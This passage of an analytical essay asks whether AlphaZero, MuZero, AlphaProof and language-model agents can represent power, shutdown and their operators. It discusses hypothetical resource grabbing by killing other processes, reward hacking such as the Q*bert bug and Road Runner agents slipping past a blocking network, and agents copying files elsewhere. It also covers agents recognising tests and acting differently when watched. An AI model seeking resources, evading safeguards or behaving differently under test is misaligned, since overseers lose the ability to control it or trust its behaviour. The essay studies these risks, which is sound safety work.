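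A MuZero agent trained on the off-switch grid that Leike and colleagues built would probably learn that pressing the button raises its later rewards. This would again be only part of an answer to the second question, about being turned off, because it covers one button in one corridor. The knowledge might be useless if the switch looked different or a person stood beside it. Chess, Go and Atari games don't provide even this partial answer, because nothing in them corresponds to the machine's off switch.

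The weights might still hold some general information about power that no input brings out. This could hardly amount to strategic awareness, because planning compares actions, and information that raises or lowers the value of every move equally doesn't change which move the agent chooses. To guide a plan, information about power has to make the agent's predictions differ between a future in which it gains power and one in which it doesn't. In these games, the network can't distinguish those two futures.

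### Power inside the game

For a chess player, Carlsmith's two questions become "What would happen if I had another rook?" and "What would happen if I tried to stop that pawn from becoming a queen?" AlphaZero's evaluations and search predict both outcomes better than a person could. Material and mobility, which McGrath and colleagues found useful for predicting AlphaZero's value estimates, resemble power in Carlsmith's sense because they help with many different plans.

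For a formal definition of power, Carlsmith refers to work that Turner and colleagues published in 2020. Their idea is to draw a reward function $R$ at random and find out how well an agent could do from a state $s$ if that were its goal, then average over many such draws:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest value any policy can achieve from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$ now, because the agent receives that reward whatever it does. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

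Suppose a hallway leads to three rooms, the agent stays forever in whichever room it enters, and each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of the three rewards is 0.75 on average, so the hallway's power is 0.75. A hallway with only one room has a power of 0.5, the lowest possible with these rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions drawn this way, the best policy tends to steer towards states that keep more final outcomes within reach, provided the agent hardly discounts the future.

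The definition applies to chess if we treat how the opponent plays as a fixed part of the environment. A middlegame position with many options has high power, since a player with almost any goal for the board could come close to achieving it. A finished game has the least power, because nothing more can happen.

AlphaZero's reward is therefore far from typical. AlphaZero is rewarded only for reaching one kind of ending, which reduces power in this sense to the minimum. In the queen-sacrifice position, both sides start with 17 points of material, counting a queen as nine, a rook as five and a pawn as one. White wins with eight points left against Black's 12. AlphaZero keeps its pieces when they help it win and gives them up when that wins faster or more surely. In losing chess, a variant won by the first player to run out of pieces, the same training method should produce an agent that tries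 to get rid of its queen.

AlphaZero's protection of its material does support one part of the worry about power-seeking AI. Nobody programmed AlphaZero to value material, and its training target is only the result of the game. It learned to protect this general-purpose resource because material helps it win. People who worry that AI systems will seek money or servers expect that behaviour to arise in the same way. MuZero's Ms. Pacman agent probably learned something similar about the pellets that let the player eat the ghosts for a while. If so, its model represents the results of gaining power over the other characters in the game.

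The knowledge doesn't carry over to anything outside the game. AlphaZero's estimate of a rook's worth depends on a grid that marks where the rooks are, and the network has no grid for servers or bank accounts. A good chess player can use the words "initiative" and "sacrifice" to think about a business deal, whether or not that helps. AlphaZero would need new inputs, new actions and new training, and its knowledge of the new domain would come from that training.

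### Gaining resources without a model of them

An agent might also gain something like power without representing it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, starts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to pursue certain useful subgoals, such as acquiring more computing power. AlphaZero does nothing to get more computing power, although the extra search would make it stronger.

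Commenters on Rohin Shah's Alignment Forum post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) argued about this. One pointed out that Omohundro had used a chess program as his motivating example. Chess and Go programs had since become superhuman, and none had tried to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up resources. Another commenter thought that a tree search would never arrive at this behavior, though a chess program produced by simulated evolution might.

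A reply described how a search like AlphaZero's could do it. Suppose the search tree's memory use has no working limit. Some ways of exploring a game produce much larger trees than others. When the computer runs out of memory, its operating system may stop a program to free some, possibly one unrelated to chess. The search can then store a larger tree, judge positions better and win more often. Training would strengthen the way of exploring that led to this, although the agent had no information that the other programs existed. The commenter compared it to a program that evolved to play tic-tac-toe on boards so large that its opponents crashed.

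The story fits AlphaZero's published design badly. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move however much memory is free, so stopping another program wouldn't deepen its search. The search tree also needs little memory. Even in MuZero, which can store a latent state of 16,384 numbers for each position, 800 states take about 52 megabytes at four bytes per number. In self-play, both sides would share any benefit, so neither would gain an advantage. The policy also learns to imitate the search's visit counts and gets no signal about whether a wider search would have been worth the extra resources.

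The commenter anticipated part of this, and allowed that the benefit might appear only as noise in the value estimates of AlphaZero's network. A variant whose network directly controls how the tree grows could learn from the benefit. That variant would also need a search whose size depends on the available memory, and a form of selection in which an agent with more memory beats one with less. So the scenario is possible for some systems related to AlphaZero, if their operators are careless, but very unlikely for AlphaZero itself.

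The commenter who had raised the matter replied that the story was about leaky abstractions. An abstraction is a simplified description that leaves out details, and it leaks when those details affect the result anyway. "AlphaZero chooses chess moves" leaves out memory, which matters in the story. On this view, theorems about goal-directed agents would be little help to a programmer, who would do better to think about memory and limit it. Even a proof that the program's own code is correct might not cover memory that the operating system manages.

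That is good practical advice, but another participant in the thread drew a more worrying lesson from the same story. People might conclude that a powerful process is safe because it doesn't match their idea of a dangerous agent, when that idea is itself a leaky abstraction. The same applies to Carlsmith's parenthesis, since "limited to the Go board" describes what AlphaGo's models cover, not what running AlphaGo can do to the computer.

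### Cases that people have recorded

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many similar examples from other systems. In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. They used an evolution strategy, which varies a network's weights at random and favours the variations that score well. The agent came across what seems to have been an unknown bug. After a certain sequence of jumps, the level would sometimes start flashing and the score would climb rapidly until someone reset the game.

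The agent exploited a fault in the game's program without needing to represent a program or a fault. MuZero could have learned the same trick if it had found it by chance. Its model would then predict high rewards after those jumps, and its search would plan for them. This would be real planning, but the latent state would represent the situation much like any other high-reward situation in Q*bert, and not as a bug, because recognizing a bug requires knowing what the programmers intended.

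The Q*bert bug appears on the screen and in the score, so it is still part of the environment the agent observes. Two experiments on evolved circuits come closer to the memory story. In 1996 Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell a low tone from a high one without timing components. The winning circuit worked only with parts that weren't connected to the rest, perhaps because they affected it through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported trying to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular signal. Evolution produced a radio that picked up signals from the computers in the laboratory.

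Neither circuit modeled its surroundings or planned. Selection alone fitted them to features of the room that their designers hadn't thought about. These cases show that keeping whatever scores best can produce systems that exploit surroundings they don't represent. They are weaker evidence about AlphaZero, because a circuit is directly exposed to the physics of the room, while a chess program affects its computer only indirectly, such as through the memory and time it uses. None of the three cases involved AlphaZero or MuZero.

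### How this differs from planning for power

If a program regularly ended up with more memory because other programs had stopped, an onlooker might well say that it wanted memory. Shah's post shows why that description is cheap. Take any policy at all, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

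The policy scores 1, the highest possible score, at every step, so it perfectly maximises $U$. This works even for a robot that only twitches. But we can write down $U$ only if we already know what the policy does in every situation, so $U$ doesn't help us predict anything new. Shah concludes that we can't infer goals just because behaviour maximises something.

The claim that a program wants memory is evidence of a plan only if we can use it to predict what the program would do when circumstances change. Thompson's circuit, which had no plan behind it, worked less well when he moved it to a different part of the chip. Further evolution repaired it there, but it then did worse in the original place. It worked perfectly only over a range of about ten degrees, the temperatures it was exposed to during two weeks of evolution. An engineer who understood why the disconnected parts mattered could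 have allowed for the new location in advance.

Suppose the operators of the imaginary chess program limited its memory. A program with only a trained habit would keep searching widely for no benefit until further training removed the habit. An agent that planned with a model of the computer could look for more memory elsewhere or for a way to lift the limit, even if it had never done either before. Carlsmith has this difference in mind when he contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't "trying" to stay. He considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer analogy for power-seeking AI because selection or a designer has shaped them to spread, although they don't plan either.

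A learned side effect can still be hard to remove while training continues. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents learn to lose a life on purpose at the right moment so that they can repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues reported training a separate network to block the actions that led to such deaths. This cut the deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but didn't end them, because random exploration could turn up ways of dying that the blocking network failed to recognise. The agent needn't have represented the blocking network to get past it, since training could find the gaps by trial and error, though from outside the behaviour looks like an attempt to get round its supervisors.

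A safeguard may therefore fail repeatedly even if the agent isn't deliberately working against the operator. In the Road Runner case, stopping training ends the search for new gaps, though the agent keeps the tricks it has already learned. A strategically aware planner could continue looking for gaps after training stopped, using the model it already had.

### A verdict for each sense

| Sense of "strategically aware" | AlphaZero and MuZero in board games and Atari | What would change the verdict |
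|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's full definition | No | Plans that take account of power outside the game, including kinds the agent never met in training |
| A small degree of the same thing | Zero for any power that leaves the agent's input unchanged | An input that varies with such power, as KataGo's search-size input does |
| Knowledge of power within the game | Yes, though MuZero's model is less reliable for moves it rarely plays | Evidence that the agents play well without predicting what material or mobility leads to |
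| Effects on their surroundings that they don't represent | Possible in principle, unlikely with the published designs, and not awareness in any case | A trained agent whose habits of search bring it more resources |

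## Whether the narrowness comes from the algorithm or the training

AlphaZero and MuZero have no model of power outside their games. One explanation is that the learning method produces narrow agents wherever people use it, because an agent that learns only what helps it predict rewards and choose actions will leave out everything else. Another is that the narrowness comes from the games, and the same method would produce a model of people and machines if they affected the agent's rewards and appeared in its data.

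The two corridors with the lamp suggest that the narrowness comes from the training, at least in principle. Both used the same method, and changing the reward was enough to make the lamp worth encoding. But in practice the algorithm could still be the cause. A game's result is a single number, and a model may learn very little from it about something as complicated as a person. In Vakalis's experiments, models trained on a value mixed from four hidden variables encoded little in their latent state beyond the mixture itself.

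Agents that keep part of the method but have broader goals, tasks or data can help to separate the two explanations.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

MuZero pursues one objective. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know if it can pursue many. The goals they considered consist of simple parts, each of which requires the agent to reach some state or take some action, either immediately, on the next step or eventually. Parts can follow one another in a fixed order, and a goal can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of parts in its longest sequence.

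An agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if, on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal its environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Letcher and colleagues recovered the same information from an agent's values, but this proof uses only how the agent behaves when offered bets.

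Suppose the agent in the first corridor, where the lamp doesn't affect the reward, can walk back out of cell 5, so that it can always return. Its new goal is to run a test fifty times: stand in cell 2 while the lamp is on, wait one step, and see whether the lamp goes off. With its first action, it must also bet on whether the lamp will go off in at most $r$ of the tests or in more than $r$. The agent can't influence the lamp, so the best it can do is choose the likelier side. For $r = 14$ that is "more than 14", with a probability of 0.55. For $r = 15$ it is "at most 15", with a probability of 0.57. A competent agent therefore changes its bet at $r = 15$, and 15 out of 50 is 0.3, the lamp's true chance of switching.

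Nothing in MuZero's training requires it to encode the lamp in this corridor. An agent with the same camera has to encode the lamp if it can take on goals about it. The range of goals is part of the training, so this result supports the view that the narrowness comes from the training.

### How accurate the model has to be

If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues show that

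$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For goals up to depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the denominator is 100 × 0.9 = 90. A transition with a probability of 0.5 has a maximum error of $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible.

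The bets show how this can happen. An event with a 1% chance per trial has about a 61% chance of never happening in 50 trials. A perfect agent therefore bets that it will happen "at most 0 times", and so would an agent that had never learned that the event was possible. Longer chains of trials would distinguish the two agents. The maximum error falls below the probability itself only when the depth exceeds roughly $2/\big(P(1-\delta)\big)$, which is about 220 for a 1% event and 22,000 for a one-in-10,000 event.

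This matters for shutdown, which is normally rare. If the operators halt an agent about once in 10,000 steps, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned about halting, even if it is very good at goals with hundreds of parts. The agent may have learned about it anyway, since the theorem gives only the minimum an agent must have learned. If someone gave it the goal of bringing about a halt, it would have to know which action offers the best chance, though not how small that chance is.

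The result requires long chains. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect at reaching goals on the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and the same action is right whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.8 and 0.7.

However, the proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of simple bets, not at every goal. Those bets are enough to recover a model that could, in principle, support planning for any other task in the same environment. So an agent trained on enough different tasks could learn more about its environment than its designers intended.

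Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the accuracy of these agents' models. The models they recovered from the agents still had low average errors, and the errors shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives. These results are encouraging for the theory, but the environment is far smaller than chess.

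### Two limits of the result

The theorem covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. A chess program that could achieve any goal you set it on the board, such as bringing both knights to the far side and then losing a bishop, would have to encode in great detail how chess works. It would still need no information about the computer it runs on, because no board position describes that computer. MuZero doesn't meet the theorem's condition even within chess, because it was trained only to win.

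The other limit is that the agent must be able to get from every state to every other, because the proof relies on repeating the same trial many times. A permanent shutdown breaks this assumption because no action leads out of it. A shutdown followed by a restart doesn't have to break it, just as a captured queen comes back in the next game.

An agent may still have to learn about permanent shutdown to be competent. Suppose a robot can fetch parts by two routes, one with a 1% chance of permanent shutdown per trip and the other with a 10% chance. Taking the riskier route once multiplies the robot's chance of success by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which is within the allowed failure rate of 0.1. Taking it twice multiplies the chance by about 0.83, which is too low. On a goal that needs ten trips, the robot must therefore take the safer route at least nine times. To do this, it has to distinguish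 the routes, but it doesn't need to know why one is riskier or that anyone is responsible.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two other assumptions, that the agent sees the whole state and that it never acts at random. Random choices make an agent harder to read. An agent that tosses a coin on every bet reveals nothing, yet it still achieves at least half the best possible success rate, so the new theorem requires a failure rate below 0.5. The guarantee is also weaker at the same depth of 101 and failure rate of 0.1:

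| True probability | Maximum error, agent that never acts at random | Maximum error, agent that may act at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.049 |

When states are hidden, the agent must still encode the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals refer to the hidden states, and the agent can carry out the trials by moving at random for as long as necessary. It only has to know which side of the bet is more likely, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out.

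Cifuentes points out that this changes if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If all observations are identical, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can work out the probabilities from the behaviour. For an agent to learn about operators it can't see, its goals or rewards would have to depend on them, and MuZero's rewards in chess, Go and Atari don't depend on its operators. The extension also still assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover permanent shutdown.

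Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy encodes a model, but they don't show that the agent plans with it. An agent could meet their conditions without being an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense.

### One model trained on many games

ScaleZero, the transformer-based version of MuZero introduced earlier, tests the effect of broader tasks. Its predecessor, UniZero, also searches in a learned latent space. Like several other successors to MuZero, UniZero learns to predict the encoding of the next observation as well, so its model isn't limited to what affects the reward.

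Training on more tasks didn't automatically produce a broader model. *One Model for All Tasks* trained a single UniZero model on eight Atari games. The model quickly mastered Pong, but in Seaquest, a more complicated submarine game, it improved at first and then collapsed. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input. The paper suggests that the easier games dominated training and changed the network in ways that harmed its play in the harder ones.

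ScaleZero reduces this interference with a *mixture of experts*, which sends each input through one of eight specialised sub-networks and one shared by all inputs. Across 26 Atari games, a single ScaleZero model averaged 0.39, compared with 0.38 for 26 separate UniZero models, on a scale where 1 is a human tester's score. ScaleZero's median was lower, 0.16 against 0.21. These scores are low partly because the agents trained on very little data.

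It's unclear how much knowledge ScaleZero shares between games. The researchers suggest that the model transfers general facts, such as how objects move, from simple games to complex ones. But they didn't measure this directly, and in their plot of the latent states each game forms its own cluster. A single network could reach these scores by holding many narrow models side by side. The researchers also trained separate models for Atari, simulated robots and text games.

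In Atari and robot control, ScaleZero learned entirely from its own play. It uses outside knowledge only in text games, such as the adventure game Zork, where the agent reads English descriptions of rooms and objects. A text encoder pretrained on other writing turns each description into a vector, and the search starts from a latent state based on that vector. Planning therefore uses outside knowledge, but the paper doesn't compare this encoder with one trained from scratch, so we don't know how much the pretraining helps. In Atari, the researchers also tried an image encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, but it gave no consistent benefit, so outside knowledge seems to help only if it fits the task.

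Two ScaleZero experiments bear on what an agent knows about its own circumstances. In one, the researchers gave the model a label for the game it was playing. This sped up early learning on simple games but made little difference later on complex ones, perhaps because the screen already shows which game it is. In the other, the training code stopped training the agent on each robot task once its score on that task passed a threshold. The agent's performance then determined how its training continued, but nothing in its observations described this rule.

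Training on more tasks broadened these agents' abilities, but only to what those tasks covered. That fits the view that the narrowness comes from the training. But the collapse on Seaquest supports part of the case that it comes from the algorithm, which may fail to learn something useful even when the data contain it.

### AlphaProof starts with human mathematics

AlphaProof keeps AlphaZero's search but changes much of the rest of the system. Its environment is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A state consists of the facts available so far and the claims still to prove. An action is a *tactic*, a short piece of text that tells Lean how to take the next step. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so the value of a state estimates how many steps remain. Lean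 carries out every tactic during the search, just as AlphaZero's rules code carries out every chess move, so AlphaProof doesn't need a learned model of what its actions do.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof began with human work. Its network, which has three billion weights, first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written. After that, it started learning from its own proofs, but a tenth of each training batch still came from the human ones. Its practice problems also came from people. A version of Gemini translated about a million of them into Lean, usually in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal problems.

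AlphaProof's planning relies heavily on what the network has learned from human writing, which affects both which steps the search considers and which it tries first. In chess, the rules code can list every legal move, so the search can try even a move with a tiny prior. Nobody can list every possible tactic, because a tactic can be almost any text, so AlphaProof's search tries only tactics that the network proposes, although the network proposes more at states the search visits often.

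At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. For each, it spent two to three days training on Gemini-written variations of the problem. Hubert and colleagues don't report a version without the initial training on text, so their results can't show how much of AlphaProof's skill depends on that training.

The results by subject are weak evidence that the training data matter. The Gemini translator correctly translated 81% of the algebra problems in a sample from olympiads, 77% of the number theory problems and 33% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof, after extra training on each problem, solved 73%, 76% and 20% of past olympiad problems in the same subjects. Poor translations may have given it worse practice in combinatorics, but combinatorics may also be harder for both systems, and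 three subjects are too few to tell.

AlphaProof's weights may contain information about computers and the people who use them, because the code it was trained on often deals with both. But during search, the network receives only the state of the proof, so, like AlphaZero's network, it cannot detect its operators' plans. Its actions can change only the proof, so information about operators would not help the search even if the weights contain it.

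The hardware still affects what AlphaProof learns. Lean stops any tactic that takes too long, and when two tactics lead to the same state, the search chooses between them by length and running time, favouring shorter and faster ones. Because AlphaProof trains on the proofs it finds, its training data favours tactics that run quickly on Google's machines. The network can learn to prefer these tactics without representing the machines. Failed attempts never reach the training data, so the network learns nothing from attempts that run out of computing budget.

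### Language models learn about actions by reading

AlphaProof's early training differs from AlphaZero's in both the data and the training target, so it is hard to say whether the algorithm or the training is responsible for the difference between the systems. If MuZero observed text but kept its usual targets, it would still learn only what helped it predict rewards, values and moves. A model trained to predict text has to learn whatever helps it predict the next word, even if no reward depends on it.

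Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains how learning to predict text can include learning about actions. Text describes events, what people do and what follows, so predicting different parts of it requires different kinds of knowledge. For example, a passage about a frozen computer might continue with someone pulling out the plug. Predicting this requires knowing what people do in such situations, much like a policy. If the text says that someone pulled out the plug, predicting that the screen went dark requires knowing what the action does, like MuZero's dynamics function. If the text says only that the screen suddenly went dark, the model may have to infer which action caused it.

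A language model can therefore learn that people switch off computers even if it has never been switched off or lost any reward. Text is a third source from which a model can learn about operators and shutdown, in addition to the observations and rewards that MuZero learns from. Neither explanation of MuZero's narrowness fully covers this case, because it depends on both the training method, which is predicting text, and the data, which is text about people.

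Whether planning uses this knowledge depends on how the system is built. AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write proofs and a program to check them. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that it solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A simpler version of the agent solved the same nine Erdős problems, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This suggests that a strong language model can supply much of what specialised training used to. But the simpler version was tested only on problems the full system had already solved, so the result can't show that the two are equally good.

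In these systems, general knowledge can help choose the next step of a proof, but the checker responds only to mathematics. An agent that can also send messages, run programs or spend money has many more uses for what it has read about people and machines. Its plans could include copying files to another computer or asking someone for access, because the text it learned from describes both. Neither requires a new search algorithm, only a wider range of actions and knowledge acquired before training on the task.

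### Recognising a test

A language-model agent might represent that someone is testing it. We can't find out whether it does by studying MuZero, because the reasons MuZero can't represent a test don't apply to language models.

MuZero's input in a test game is the same as in any other game that reaches the same position. A language-model agent receives instructions, files and messages, and these often differ between a test and real use. A tester might invent a company whose employees all have similar names, or leave a password in an unusually convenient place. The model's training text also contains descriptions of exams, software tests and experiments on AI systems, and a model that recognises such situations will better predict how the text continues. Karvonen's chess model similarly learned to estimate the players' skill without receiving their ratings.

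An agent that concludes it is being tested could use that knowledge to behave differently. For MuZero, the value of a move doesn't depend on who is watching.

Outside knowledge can also mislead an agent, which is probably why one of Çağatan and Zhao's language models mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect. A model could just as easily mistake a test for real use, or real use for a test. Finding out requires experiments on the model itself. For example, an experimenter could change only the details that make a task look like a test and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

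One part of the argument about AlphaZero also applies to language models. A network with fixed weights can't distinguish situations that give it identical inputs, so a language model can't tell a realistic enough test from real use, however much it has read about testing. But it may still have learned that strange requests are usually tests, and might then treat a strange but real request as a test.
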